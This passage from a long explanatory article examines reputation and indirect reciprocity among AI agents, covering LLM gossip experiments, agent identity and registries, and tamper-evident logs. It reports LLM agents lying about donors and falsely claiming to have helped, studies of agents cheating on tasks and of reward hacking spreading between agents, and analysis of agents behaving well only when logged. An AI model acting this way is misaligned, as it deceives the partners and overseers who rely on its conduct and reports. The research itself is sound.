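| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 | 58 | 54 | 81 | 10 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0 | 73 | 46 | 0 | 56 | 3 |
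| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 82 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0 | 69 | 69 | 0 | 36 | 19 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 100 | 2 | 99 | 20 |

Gossip increased cooperation in every model. Results for Gemini and Qwen varied so much between runs that some runs must have ended in near-complete cooperation and others in almost none, as expected if both outcomes are equilibria.

The version with a known end serves as a control. No agent has a reason to help in the last round, so none has a reason to help in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Both versions stopped after 36 rounds, so only the description differed. When the end was known, six of the eight models hardly ever helped, even with gossip, which suggests that they had been responding to the incentive in the other version and not just to friendly messages. GPT-4o Mini helped almost every time in both versions.

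Changing γ gave similar results. At γ = 0.1, where helping isn't advantageous, DeepSeek Reasoner never helped and o4-mini helped 1 per cent of the time. At γ = 0.5, where helping is advantageous, they helped 80 and 97 per cent of the time respectively. But GPT-4o Mini always helped at both values, and Kimi helped about half the time even at 0.1.

Zhu's team conclude that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, are more sensitive to incentives than ordinary chat models, not less cooperative. The averages support this. When agents could gossip and the game had no known end, the four models the team class as reasoning models helped 85 per cent of the time and the four chat models 87 per cent. With a known end, the figures were below 1 per cent and about 38 per cent. DeepSeek Chat was an exception among the chat models, following the theory about as closely as any reasoning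 model.

Gossip also worked in a simulated market with six sellers and six buyers, where sellers could save money by supplying poor goods. When buyers could post reviews, the share of high-quality goods rose from 11 to 99 per cent with DeepSeek Reasoner, but only from 0 to 13 per cent with GPT-4o Mini.

### Short messages and false ones

Zhu's team argue that a single bit can't replace gossip in words, but cooperation fell most when agents had no agreed meaning for the bit. Average cooperation across the eight models was 86 per cent with full gossip, 77 per cent when the prompt explained that 1 was approval and 0 a warning, and 43 per cent with an unexplained bit. With so few runs, the gap between 86 and 77 could easily be chance. Words seem to help mainly because agents can already interpret praise and criticism. In two-label models of indirect reciprocity, everyone shares this understanding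 by assumption.

Some agents lied without being told to. A Gemini agent praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had refused, and a Qwen agent condemned a donor that had helped. In a separate test, Zhu's team added two colluding agents that always refused to help, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the colluders. An agent that helps a colluder and then reads a false complaint about itself has good evidence that the colluder lies, though the two won't meet again.

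Letting donors report on themselves did more damage. DeepSeek Reasoner still always helped and told the truth, and o4-mini helped 94 per cent of the time. But cooperation fell from 94 to 15 per cent with LLaMA, from 73 to 22 per cent with Kimi and from 69 to 0 per cent with Qwen, as donors refused to help and often claimed that they had. The system was robust to such lies with only some of the models, although Zhu's team describe it as robust to them.

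### Weaker results with newer models

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared reputation with three other ways of supporting cooperation, using six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They averaged payoffs over four games, on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
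| Reputation, with partners' past acts and those of their past partners | 0.23 |
| Reputation, with partners' past acts only | 0.32 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 |
| A mediator that can act for the players | 0.70 |
| Contracts with payments between players | 0.80 |

Reputation did worst of the arrangements, although in theory each can sustain full cooperation. Adding the information agents need to recognise justified defection didn't help, though the difference between the two reputation scores is small compared with their uncertainty.

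The agents' behaviour suggests why. They refused 80 to 100 per cent of partners who had just defected, but cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with those who had no record. They also cooperated more when future rounds became less likely, the opposite of what the theory predicts and of what most of Zhu's models did.

Tewolde and colleagues used newer models, but their agents also saw bare records of the last three rounds instead of verbal judgments, and different models played together. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, the benefit of cooperating was only twice its cost. Two of the other games, a public goods game and a pricing game, were difficult for several models even when the same partners met repeatedly. The results show that success with gossip in one game doesn't carry over to reputation systems in general, but with so many differences in setup, they don't show that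 newer models respond less to reputation.

Experiments like these can show that information changes what agents do, because little else differs between conditions. They are much weaker evidence about agents doing real work. The prompts state every payoff and tell the agents to be selfish, whereas a deployed agent works on a user's task and has to guess the consequences of its choices. Nine copies of one model reading the same log probably interpret it similarly, which avoids the disagreements that make private assessment so difficult. Messages are free, and agents can't change their names. Most of the models date from 2024 or 2025, and companies have since released more capable ones.

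A better test would separate an agent's response to other agents' reputations from its concern for its own. *SODE* (2026) includes such a test, which independently varies whether an agent sees its partner's record and whether the prompt describes the agent's choice as public or anonymous.

### Language models as judges

People may also ask language models what to think of someone. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions of a donor who helped or refused to help a recipient. Each description included the recipient's reputation, and the model had to call the donor good or bad.

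Nearly all the models agreed that helping a good recipient is good and refusing one is bad. Most also approved of helping a bad recipient, but they disagreed about refusing one, so their norms lay between image scoring and simple standing. Within most model families, newer and larger versions were closer to simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. Grok 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed no consistent rule for bad recipients. For nearly all the models, verdicts also varied with the gender and cultural background suggested by people's names, though the situation had a larger effect.

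Pires and colleagues then simulated 100 people who fully adopt a model's judgments and can be ALLC players, ALLD players or discriminators. With public reputations and b = 5c, people cooperated about 96 per cent of the time under stern judging, 75 per cent under simple standing, 51 per cent under image scoring and 24 per cent under shunning. Most of the language models' norms would therefore produce cooperation between 50 and 75 per cent of the time. The order changed when reputations were private. Cooperation nearly vanished under Llama 3.3 70B's norm but remained moderate under Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm, which is close to image scoring.

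This makes it hard to improve a model's judgments by instruction. When Pires and colleagues told models that their goal was to maximise cooperation, the models moved towards image scoring. In the simulation, this shift helps if reputations are private, but if they are public it worsens the judgments of a model that started near simple standing.

The simulation assumes that people accept every verdict the model gives, which is unlikely. It may also understate how much a shared adviser would bring opinions together. If everyone describes the same act to one model in the same way, they should get nearly the same verdict, as they would from a single source of gossip. But if they disagree about the recipient and the model's verdicts depend on the recipient's reputation, its verdicts will reflect that disagreement.

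### Learning the value of a reputation

Language models learn about reputation from human writing. An agent that learns only from its own rewards has a harder task, because the benefit of helping comes later, from someone else, and depends on what others have said in the meantime. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this problem. Its learner, which is not a language model, observes how others act and gossip and fits a model of each one. It then uses calculus to work out how a small change in its behaviour would affect its reputation, the help it later receives and so its total payoff.

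In one test, the learner faced two opponents with fixed strategies. One always refused to help, while the other helped more when its own reputation and its partner's were good. The learner learned whom to help and what to report, and earned 99 per cent of the payoff expected from full cooperation. Agents trained with standard learning methods ended up refusing almost everyone. But the learner joined a group that already responded to reputation. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which learning agents developed cooperation from scratch only when the researchers added agents with fixed strategies or an extra reward.

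When Lin and colleagues prevented pairs from meeting again, leaving only indirect reciprocity, the payoff fell to 79 per cent. The learner still distinguished between recipients when deciding whom to help, but it gave every donor the same report. Its reports now had much less effect on its own payoff, so it had little reason to learn to make them informative.

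## Public reputation systems and the problem of identity

A public rating system collects reports about each person and shows everyone the same score. This turns private assessment into public assessment, under which the leading eight norms work best. Looking up a score also takes little effort, which matters because donors gain little from doing so when nearly everyone is good.

Users still have to write the reports, usually without reward, so the free-rider problem remains. A seller's average rating shows whether past partners were satisfied but not who they were, so it resembles image scoring more than standing.

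### Evidence from online marketplaces

Real buyers respond to reputations much less strongly than discriminators do in the models. In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) ran a randomised experiment with an established eBay dealer. He sold matched pairs of lots of vintage postcards, one lot under his usual identity and the other under one of his new identities. Buyers were willing to pay the established identity more, by 8.1 per cent of the selling price. At that rate, a seller who kept a buyer's money and lost his record as a result would lose the same amount through lower prices only after about 12 more sales of the same size. In a second experiment, one or two negative comments made no difference to what buyers would pay a new seller.

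Missing reviews matter more than the models suggest. Kim and Murase found that partial reporting doesn't weaken the incentive to help, but they assumed that observers are equally likely to see help and refusals. On eBay, buyers are less willing to leave a rating after a bad experience than after a good one. Suppose users report help with probability q₁ and refusals with probability q₂. A bad player recovers only when somebody reports her help, so a good label is worth b/q₁. A good player who refuses a good recipient loses that label with probability q₂, so helping is worthwhile only if

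(q₂/q₁)b > c.

With b = 5 and c = 1, the incentive disappears once users report help more than five times as often as refusals, for example if they report 60 per cent of helpful acts but only 10 per cent of refusals.

The economists Nosko and Tadelis proposed dividing a seller's positive reviews by all of the seller's transactions, so that a sale with no review lowers the score. The business school Chicago Booth gives the example of two sellers who each have 99 positive reviews and one negative one, which gives both a score of 99 per cent when only reviews are counted. If one has made 120 sales and the other 150, their new scores are about 83 and 66 per cent.

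Fear of retaliation is one reason people don't leave reports. In Suzuki and Kimura's model, every report has the same cost, k, but on eBay a negative report carried an added risk because the other party could leave one in return. The site's founder had to urge users to leave negative feedback when a seller deserved it. Sellers also used rewards to discourage negative reports. One buyer whose order had gone wrong received a cheque for more than the purchase price, with a request not to post a negative comment. The economist Maryam Saeedi found that the overall quality of the marketplace improved after eBay changed its rules on sellers who retaliated against buyers.

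Even without retaliation, ratings can lose their meaning, whereas the models assume that "good" means the same thing in every round. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022), in *Reputation Inflation*, found that average ratings of sellers had risen substantially over time in five online marketplaces. They suggest that raters give scores slightly above the average because they don't want to harm the person they are rating. This raises the average, so a score that used to be respectable now looks bad, and the next rater has to give a higher one to avoid doing harm.

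Better service could also explain rising scores. *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), an earlier version of the same paper, attributed at least 35 to 45 per cent of the increase in one marketplace to lower standards. Raters there were candid while their feedback was private, and scores began to inflate when it suddenly became public. The timing is good evidence that raters were thinking about the consequences for the person they rated. The news site Quartz mentions both guilt and fear of retaliation as drawbacks of leaving a bad review, and rules against retaliation would not remove the guilt.

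The models also assume that each report comes from a different person who saw a real act. Anyone who controls many accounts can break this assumption. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a man who defrauded the music service Spotify of millions of dollars by generating songs and streaming them from fake accounts. Fake reviews work the same way, using invented customers.

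### Starting again under a new name

The threat of a bad record deters cheating only if people can't discard the record. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied a large population whose members meet at random and play a Prisoner's Dilemma with b = 2 and c = 1. Everyone can see each identifier's full history, but players can take a new identifier at no cost, and nobody can tell a returning offender from a real newcomer.

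If players could not change their names, they could trust newcomers and punish only those who had misbehaved. When players can change names freely, one can defect, rejoin under a new name and be trusted again. The group could deter this by having everyone defect permanently after any defection, but a single mistake or malicious player would then end cooperation for everybody. Friedman and Resnick's solution is to require dues from newcomers, who must cooperate with established players even though those players may defect in return. Offenders then lose something by coming back under a new name.

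A similar condition holds in the donation game when opinions are public and errors are rare. Suppose discriminators help newcomers with probability y, and a new identity costs F. A player can expect one turn as recipient before her next turn as donor, when she can earn a good label. Being new therefore costs her (1 − y)b on average. If she refuses to help and then changes her name, she saves c, so starting afresh pays if

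c > (1 − y)b + F.

When new names are free and newcomers get full trust, the right side is zero, so a player always gains by starting over under a new name. To prevent this with b = 5 and c = 1, discriminators have to refuse newcomers at least one time in five. A fee of 0.5 would reduce this to one in ten, and a fee of 1 would make it safe to trust every newcomer.

Honest newcomers are thus penalised for what others might have done. Friedman and Resnick proved that no arrangement does substantially better than dues if the population is large and mistakes are rare but do happen. If each player stays for another round with probability w, dues reduce the average payoff by a fraction (1 − w)/(1 + w) of the payoff from full cooperation. This loss is about 5 per cent when a tenth of the players are replaced each round, and 11 per cent when a fifth are.

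A bad record also can't be worth much less than a blank one, because its owner would abandon it and start a new one. This may be why negative comments made no difference to Resnick's new sellers, whom buyers already distrusted. The 8.1 per cent discount for new sellers looks like dues, though buyers may also have doubted their competence.

Entry fees remove the need to distrust newcomers, but a fee high enough to deter rich players may keep out poor ones. Friedman and Resnick preferred "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. A trusted intermediary checks who someone is and certifies one pseudonym for them in each community. It uses a blind signature, which lets it certify a pseudonym without seeing it, much as someone could sign a document through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. People keep their privacy but can't get a second certified pseudonym in the same community. The scheme requires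 an intermediary that can tell one participant from another, which is much harder when the participants are software that anyone can copy.

### What an AI agent's record should attach to

Reputation predicts how people will behave and gives them a reason to behave well. A person's record can do both because the person who earned it also benefits from it. With an AI agent, the model's record may be the best predictor of behaviour, but a person decides how to use the agent.

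The narrowest option is to keep a record for each instance. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines an instance roughly as one user's session with a chatbot. Such a record reflects the agent's instructions and experience, but a user can open a new session at any time, so an instance is about as easy to replace as a pseudonym can be. An owner could also run many copies, let one of them cheat and then delete it. To make this harder, Chan and colleagues suggest linking each instance's identifier to those of the instances that created it. An investigator could then trace a harmful copy back to its source.

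A record for the whole model version draws on far more evidence. The safety-testing company Gray Swan has published such records since it launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 8.0 and 18.6 per cent. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reported a rate of 62.8 per cent for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. A developer's name is therefore a poor guide to any particular release. Gray Swan does the testing itself, so the tracker doesn't depend on user reports and users can't distort it with fake reviews.

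These rates may not hold for an agent working with others. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents rarely cheated when they worked alone, but 94 per cent did after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. The effect also carried over to new tasks. Two instances of one model can therefore behave very differently depending on what they have seen.

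A shared record also gives each user little reason to behave well. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same model, and one of them saves 1 by letting its agent cheat. If the resulting loss of trust amounts to 5 and all the companies share it equally, the cheating company loses only 0.005, much less than it saved. The developer bears more of the damage, so a record for the model mainly encourages the developer to train it better.

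A record can influence how people use agents only if it follows the operator who runs the agent or the owner it acts for. Chan and colleagues (2025) call this identity binding and compare it to a car's number plate. The link needn't be public, since an intermediary could hold the owner's name and reveal it only when someone has a legitimate claim. Identity binding would also help against Sybil attacks, in which one person poses as many. But it requires collecting personal data, which could leak, and less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers. Binding an agent to a company is also less effective than binding it to a person, because an owner can set up another company.

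Updates also raise the question of whether an agent should keep its record. If it does, an owner can build a good reputation with one program and then replace it with a worse one. But if every update starts a blank record, honest owners are treated as untrusted newcomers each time they fix a fault. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes treating the program itself as the identity and using cryptographic proofs to tie it to a verified operator. This would expose a substituted program, but many agents rely on a model that another company runs, and that model can change while the agent's own code stays the same.

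It is probably best to keep separate but linked records for the owner and for each model version. The owner's record would continue through updates and cover every copy, so cheating with one copy would damage the reputation of all of them. A new model version would start its own record, and buyers could give the owner's history less weight until they knew how the new version behaved.

### Identifiers and registries in practice

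Agents are already trading, though most of these questions remain open. *AI Identity* (2026) finds that no technical standard covers the whole process of delegating a task to an agent, and that no jurisdiction has established who is liable for what an autonomous agent does. In 2025, Chan and colleagues asked whether agent identifiers would need a registry or a reviewing system.

The best-known attempt to provide both is *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), which proposes public registries on the Ethereum blockchain and compatible networks. One registry gives agents identifiers, another records feedback from clients, and a third is meant for independent checks of the agents' work. ERC-8004 is still a proposed standard, according to *AgentValve* (2026), but its contracts have been running on Ethereum since January 2026.

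In the original draft, an agent that accepted a task authorised its client to leave feedback. In the version now in use, anyone except an agent's owner and authorised operators can rate it, without showing that they have dealt with it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the results on three blockchains up to May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
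|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings after removing these reviewers' feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of raising a score above 90 out of 100 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

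One top rating was enough to raise the median agent's score above 90. A long record gives little protection, because the registry averages ratings without limiting them to a scale. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9, and one more of about −155,000 would have reduced its score to zero. On Base, the median agent had received about $0.70 in payments, some 259 times the cost of changing its score.

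Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers as coordinated if their first funds came from a common source. This method may have flagged some honest strangers who used the same currency exchange, so the true shares could be lower. The finding that the ratings lack evidence doesn't depend on this method. On Base, only 6.2 per cent of reviewers had ever made the type of payment clients would normally use to pay an agent there.

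Xiong's team recommend that the registry require proof of a transaction, use medians instead of averages, limit each reviewer's influence and treat accounts with a common source of funds as one reviewer. These changes would make fake ratings harder to produce, but they wouldn't stop an owner from abandoning an identity with a bad record. Each identity is also a transferable token, so a buyer can acquire a good record that somebody else earned.

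Independent checks could reduce the reliance on ratings, but Xiong's team found no working version of the third registry. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) also reports that this registry was not yet in meaningful use. *AgentValve* warns that, for now, an agent that bases its payments directly on these scores could put an unlimited amount of money at risk.

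## Tamper-evident logs and inspectable histories among AI agents

Ratings record what other people thought of an agent, while a log of the agent's actions would let readers judge those actions directly, as long as nobody could secretly rewrite the log. Computer scientists solved most of that problem with the tamper-evident log, which lets readers detect later changes and deletions.

### How a tamper-evident log works

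These logs rely on hash functions, which turn data of any length into a short string, usually 32 bytes long. Changing a single character of the data gives a completely different hash, and nobody has a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same hash.

A Merkle tree combines the hashes of all the entries in pairs. Suppose a log has four entries with hashes A, B, C and D, and write H(x, y) for the hash of x and y together. Then

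AB = H(A, B), CD = H(C, D), and ABCD = H(AB, CD).

The last of these, ABCD, is the root. It depends on every entry, so the log's operator can sign and publish it as a fingerprint of the whole log.

Suppose Ann has a copy of the third entry and wants to know whether it is in the log. The operator sends her an inclusion proof, which consists of the hashes D and AB. She calculates C from her copy, combines it with D to get CD, and then combines AB with CD. If the result equals the published root, the entry is in the log. Each extra hash in the proof doubles the number of entries it can cover, so a log of a million entries (about 2²⁰) needs a proof of about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

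A consistency proof shows that a later log extends an earlier one. If the log grows from four to eight entries, its new root is H(ABCD, EFGH). The operator sends Ann EFGH, and she hashes it with the old root, ABCD. If the result matches the new root, the first four entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order. Other sizes need a few more hashes, but never more than 21 for a million entries.

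### The precedent of Certificate Transparency

Web browsers already depend on such logs. A browser checks a website's identity by its certificate, which comes from a company or agency called a certification authority. An authority that makes a mistake or is hacked can issue a site's certificate to someone who doesn't control the site. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes how hackers used the keys of a Dutch authority, DigiNotar, to issue hundreds of certificates in 2011.

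That attack led to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that anyone can search for certificates issued without permission. Many browsers now reject a certificate unless it comes with signed promises to include it in at least two logs, so authorities have a strong reason to log what they issue.

A dishonest operator could still show different readers different versions of a log. Each version would pass the tests above because each is consistent with itself. Readers can detect this only by comparing the signed roots they received. Two different roots for the same number of entries prove that the operator cheated.

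Engineers call this comparison gossip. It is easier to trust than most gossip because the operator's signature on each root shows that whoever passed it on didn't invent it. But somebody has to organise the comparison, and Laurie, Messeri and Stradling leave the method open in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, advising readers to treat each log as a trusted third party. Under a newer IETF draft, *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), other parties would check each log and add their own signatures to the certificates.

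### Logs for AI agents

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes the most thoroughly tested design for agents. For each action, the system records what the agent proposed to do, which safety checks it passed, whether a human approved, what happened, and which other agent had requested it. It groups the entries into batches and publishes each batch's root on a blockchain, where everyone sees the same version.

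They altered a simulated log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The table shows the percentage of changes they detected as they added each layer of protection.

| Change to the log | Plain log | Each entry contains the previous entry's hash | Merkle trees added | Roots published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited entry | 0 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Deleted entry | 0 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Reordered entries | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
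| Second version of the log | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The last row confirms that readers cannot detect a second version through hashing unless they can compare roots. The full system added about 48 millionths of a second per action. Publishing the roots for 100,000 actions would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost network built on Ethereum, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum.

Most other recent designs serve one organisation and its auditors or customers. Zorz (2026), in *Halo-record*, describes an open-source audit trail that a vendor runs but cannot edit, and its customers can check. *NovaFabric* (2026) seals a record of each agent session and keeps a separate log for each client. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) presents a system for recording policy decisions, with no public service and no way for readers to compare the records they see. *Right to History* (2026) proposes treating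 agents' actions as Certificate Transparency treats certificates.

The Agent Name Service links each AI agent to an internet domain and keeps a public log of every new version of the agent's software, but the log doesn't cover the agent's conduct. An executive at GoDaddy, the domain company behind the service, says it has been in production since November 2025.

### What a shared log would change in the models

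Bindschaedler's team tested whether people could tamper with the log unnoticed, but did not measure whether agents cooperate more when they can read it. The effects on cooperation described here are therefore inferred from the models of indirect reciprocity.

Suppose agents see one act in ten for themselves and can read about half of the others in a log. The observation probability q then rises from 0.1 to 0.55, well above the 0.2 that discriminators need when b = 5 and c = 1. This removes the first obstacle to cooperation among strangers, which is ignorance of each other's past. Under image scoring, however, a higher q can also reduce cooperation, because better-informed discriminators more often lose their reputations by refusing each other. A log is therefore much more useful to readers who excuse justified defection, who need entries that identify the recipient.

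**Error rate (μ).** Readers of an accurate log can't misperceive an act, and a program that applies a simple rule to its entries should seldom assign the wrong label, but attempts to help can still fail. If failed help is the only error and μ = 0.1, simple standing and stern judging are stable when b/c exceeds 1/(1 − μ), or 1.11, compared with 1.54 when all three kinds of error are that common. A detailed log could also show which apparent refusals were failed attempts to help, since Bindschaedler's recorder stores what an agent tried to do separately from the result. That would answer the objection that standing requires observers to know a donor's intentions.

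Murase and Hilbe found that under stern judging, people can disagree even when they all watch the same acts. Unlike those observers, readers of a log can start again from the first entry. Programs that begin with the same labels and apply the same rule to the same entries in the same order will reach the same verdicts. Opinions are then fully synchronized (h_G = 1), as under public assessment, and the leading eight norms can work as Ohtsuki and Iwasa intended. Readers may go on disagreeing if they start with different labels or if some read only the recent entries.

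**Cost of observation (k).** Automatic recording makes reports very cheap. Publishing the roots costs about $0.00002 per action. More importantly, it can shift the cost from observers to the agent being judged. Observers have no reason to pay for a log, but the agent does if others refuse to deal with anyone who doesn't keep one. When errors are rare, keeping a log is worthwhile as long as it costs less than b − c, or 4, for one turn in each role.

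Tamper-evident logging depends on agents refusing to deal with those that don't keep logs. Browser makers can impose a similar rule on all their users at once by rejecting unlogged certificates. Where nobody imposes the rule, logging is voluntary. Cloudflare found that most programs that look up internet addresses accept unlogged certificates.

### False and missing entries

A tamper-evident log proves that nobody has changed an entry since the operator published the root, but not that the entry was true to begin with. The ratings that Xiong and colleagues studied sit on blockchains, where even a withdrawn rating stays visible, yet hardly any came with evidence that the reviewer had dealt with the agent. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that if someone takes control of the computer that runs the recorder, the log protects the old entries but can't guarantee that new ones are true.

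They also state that their system doesn't guarantee that every action reaches the log (completeness). Missing refusals damage cooperation the most, as with missing reviews on eBay. With b = 5 and c = 1, a log that contains every act of help must also capture more than a fifth of refusals to sustain cooperation. Refusals are also the easiest acts to miss, since ignoring a request leaves no action to record.

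One remedy is for both sides to log requests as well as actions. If Ben's log contains a request to Ann and hers contains no answer, a reader can see that something is missing. Bindschaedler's format already supports part of this, because an entry for a delegated task points to the matching entry in the requesting agent's log.

Special hardware could also help by certifying that the recording software is running unmodified. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation took on TRACE, an open specification for such records that AMD, Intel, Microsoft and two other organisations developed. Bindschaedler and colleagues think hardware of this kind would make omissions harder but not impossible, though they haven't built or tested it.

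### Different verdicts on the same history

Even if a log is true and complete, agents built on different language models could read it and reach opposite conclusions about who is good. Pires and colleagues found that language models disagree about how to judge donors who refuse to help a known defector.

In *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026) allow for such differences by leaving judgements of behaviour to independent rating services, which can all read the same log and publish competing scores. Competition makes it harder for one biased service to ruin an agent's reputation. But if Ann and Carl rely on different services, they can again disagree privately about others' reputations, so she can't be sure that he will excuse her refusals.

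Agents could avoid arguments about justified refusals by judging each other only on their own acts. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*, studied the simplest record of this kind, a count of how often a player has defected. Two players who meet in a Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate only if both counts are below a fixed limit. Let d_C be what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, and d_D what she gains by defecting against a defector, both as multiples of the payoff from mutual cooperation. The strategy is stable only if

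d_C < d_D/(1 + d_D).

It therefore works when cooperating alone is much worse than cooperating together, as when animals mob a predator. With d_C = 0.5 and d_D = 2.5, up to 71 per cent of players can cooperate if they live long and errors are rare. In the donation game, defecting saves c whatever the partner does, so d_C and d_D are always equal and the condition fails for all values of b and c. With b = 5 and c = 1, for example, both gains are 0.25, but d_C would have to be below 0.2. Clark and colleagues show that no record limited to a player's own acts can robustly sustain cooperation in this game.

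To judge Ann in the donation game, a reader has to check Ben's history as well as hers, and perhaps the histories of the people Ben dealt with. How far back the reader must go depends on the norm. Under simple standing, readers can stop as soon as they reach an act of help, because help always earns a good label. In a cooperative population that should take only a few steps. Under stern judging, even help can earn a bad label, so the reader has to follow the chain back to the first entry. If each agent is a donor once per round on average, judging one agent after 1,000 rounds means checking about 1,000 entries.

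An operator could save readers this work by publishing everyone's current label. Readers would then have to trust the operator's calculation or repeat it.

### Who reads the log?

Checking that one entry is in a log of a million takes 640 bytes of data, but checking whether any entry is suspicious means reading them all, or about half a gigabyte at the 512 bytes per entry in Bindschaedler's system. Good organisation makes the search easier. In one simulated incident, a keyword search for the delegation behind a harmful action returned 13 entries, only one of them relevant, while a search by labelled field found it directly. The researchers wrote both the incidents and the queries, however, so investigators of real failures would probably do less well.

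The free-rider problem thus moves from reporting to auditing. Suppose a false entry lowers the payoff of each of 1,000 readers by 0.01, and the effort of finding it lowers the finder's payoff by 0.05. The readers lose 10 in total, but no single reader gains by looking, because the effort outweighs that reader's own loss.

Cloudflare's experience suggests that even self-interest may not be enough to ensure that problems in a log are noticed promptly. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, the address of one of Cloudflare's main services. Fina said they were internal tests that contained a mistake, and Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused them. The certificates appeared in public logs, but nobody alerted Cloudflare until September 2025, more than 18 months after the first was issued.

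Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice the problem, since it runs certificate logs and warns customers about suspicious certificates. It says it missed the problem because its alert system didn't cover certificates for IP addresses, and because it received too many notifications to review by hand, so it hadn't switched on alerts for all its domains. When outsiders reported the problem, staff misclassified the first two reports. If a specialist company can overlook entries about itself in a log it helps to run, agents seem unlikely to audit strangers' logs thoroughly for the common good.

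Software agents may read logs faster and for longer than people can, but somebody still has to pay for the computing time. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose, as future work, that log keepers put down a deposit that anyone who proves fraud could claim. This would reward auditors directly, but they would earn little if fraud became rare, just as a donor gains little from looking up a recipient's reputation when almost everyone is good.

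### Conduct outside the log

Kim and Murase found that recording one act in five gives donors as much incentive to help as recording them all, but their result assumes that donors can't tell which acts others will see. Under that assumption, with b = 5 and c = 1, everyone helps every time and earns 4 over one turn as donor and one as recipient. If agents know in advance which fifth of their encounters the log covers, their reputation gives them a reason to help in those but not in the rest. Average earnings then fall to 0.8, even though the log shows agents helping every time.

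A clean record is therefore weak evidence of how an agent behaves elsewhere. In the model, unpredictable sampling gives agents a better incentive than complete coverage of a few known activities, if they can't tell which encounters are sampled. Testing this with real agents would require comparing their conduct in recorded and unrecorded encounters.

### Collusion, exclusion and privacy

Reputation can enforce any norm that a group shares, including one that harms outsiders, as Panchanathan and Boyd's model implies. For example, sellers' agents could use an open log to see whether any of them had cut prices, and refuse to deal with those agents.

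Permanent records also make it harder to recover from mistakes. Under the leading eight norms, an offender regains a good reputation by helping a good recipient, but the log still contains the old offence, and readers can hold it against the agent indefinitely. Similarly, the defection counts in Clark and colleagues' model never go down and include accidents, so with any fixed limit almost everyone who lives long enough ends up with a bad record.

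Open logs also expose people who have done nothing wrong. Laurie and colleagues warn that certificate logs can reveal the names of websites that their owners hadn't advertised. They also warn that a browser requesting an inclusion proof from a log reveals which site it is visiting. Similarly, an agent that looked up Ben's history would reveal that it was considering dealing with him. Agents' logs could contain much more sensitive information, such as a client's purchases, contracts or medical questions.

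Bindschaedler's system encrypts the details and lets the operator release the key to one entry at a time. Someone without the key can confirm that an entry exists and that nobody has changed it, but can't read what the agent did. Such a record is useful in a later dispute, but it doesn't help a donor who must decide now whether the agent deserves help. Bindschaedler and colleagues hope future versions will use zero-knowledge proofs, which could show that an action complied with a stated policy without revealing the action. Readers would have to agree on the policy beforehand.
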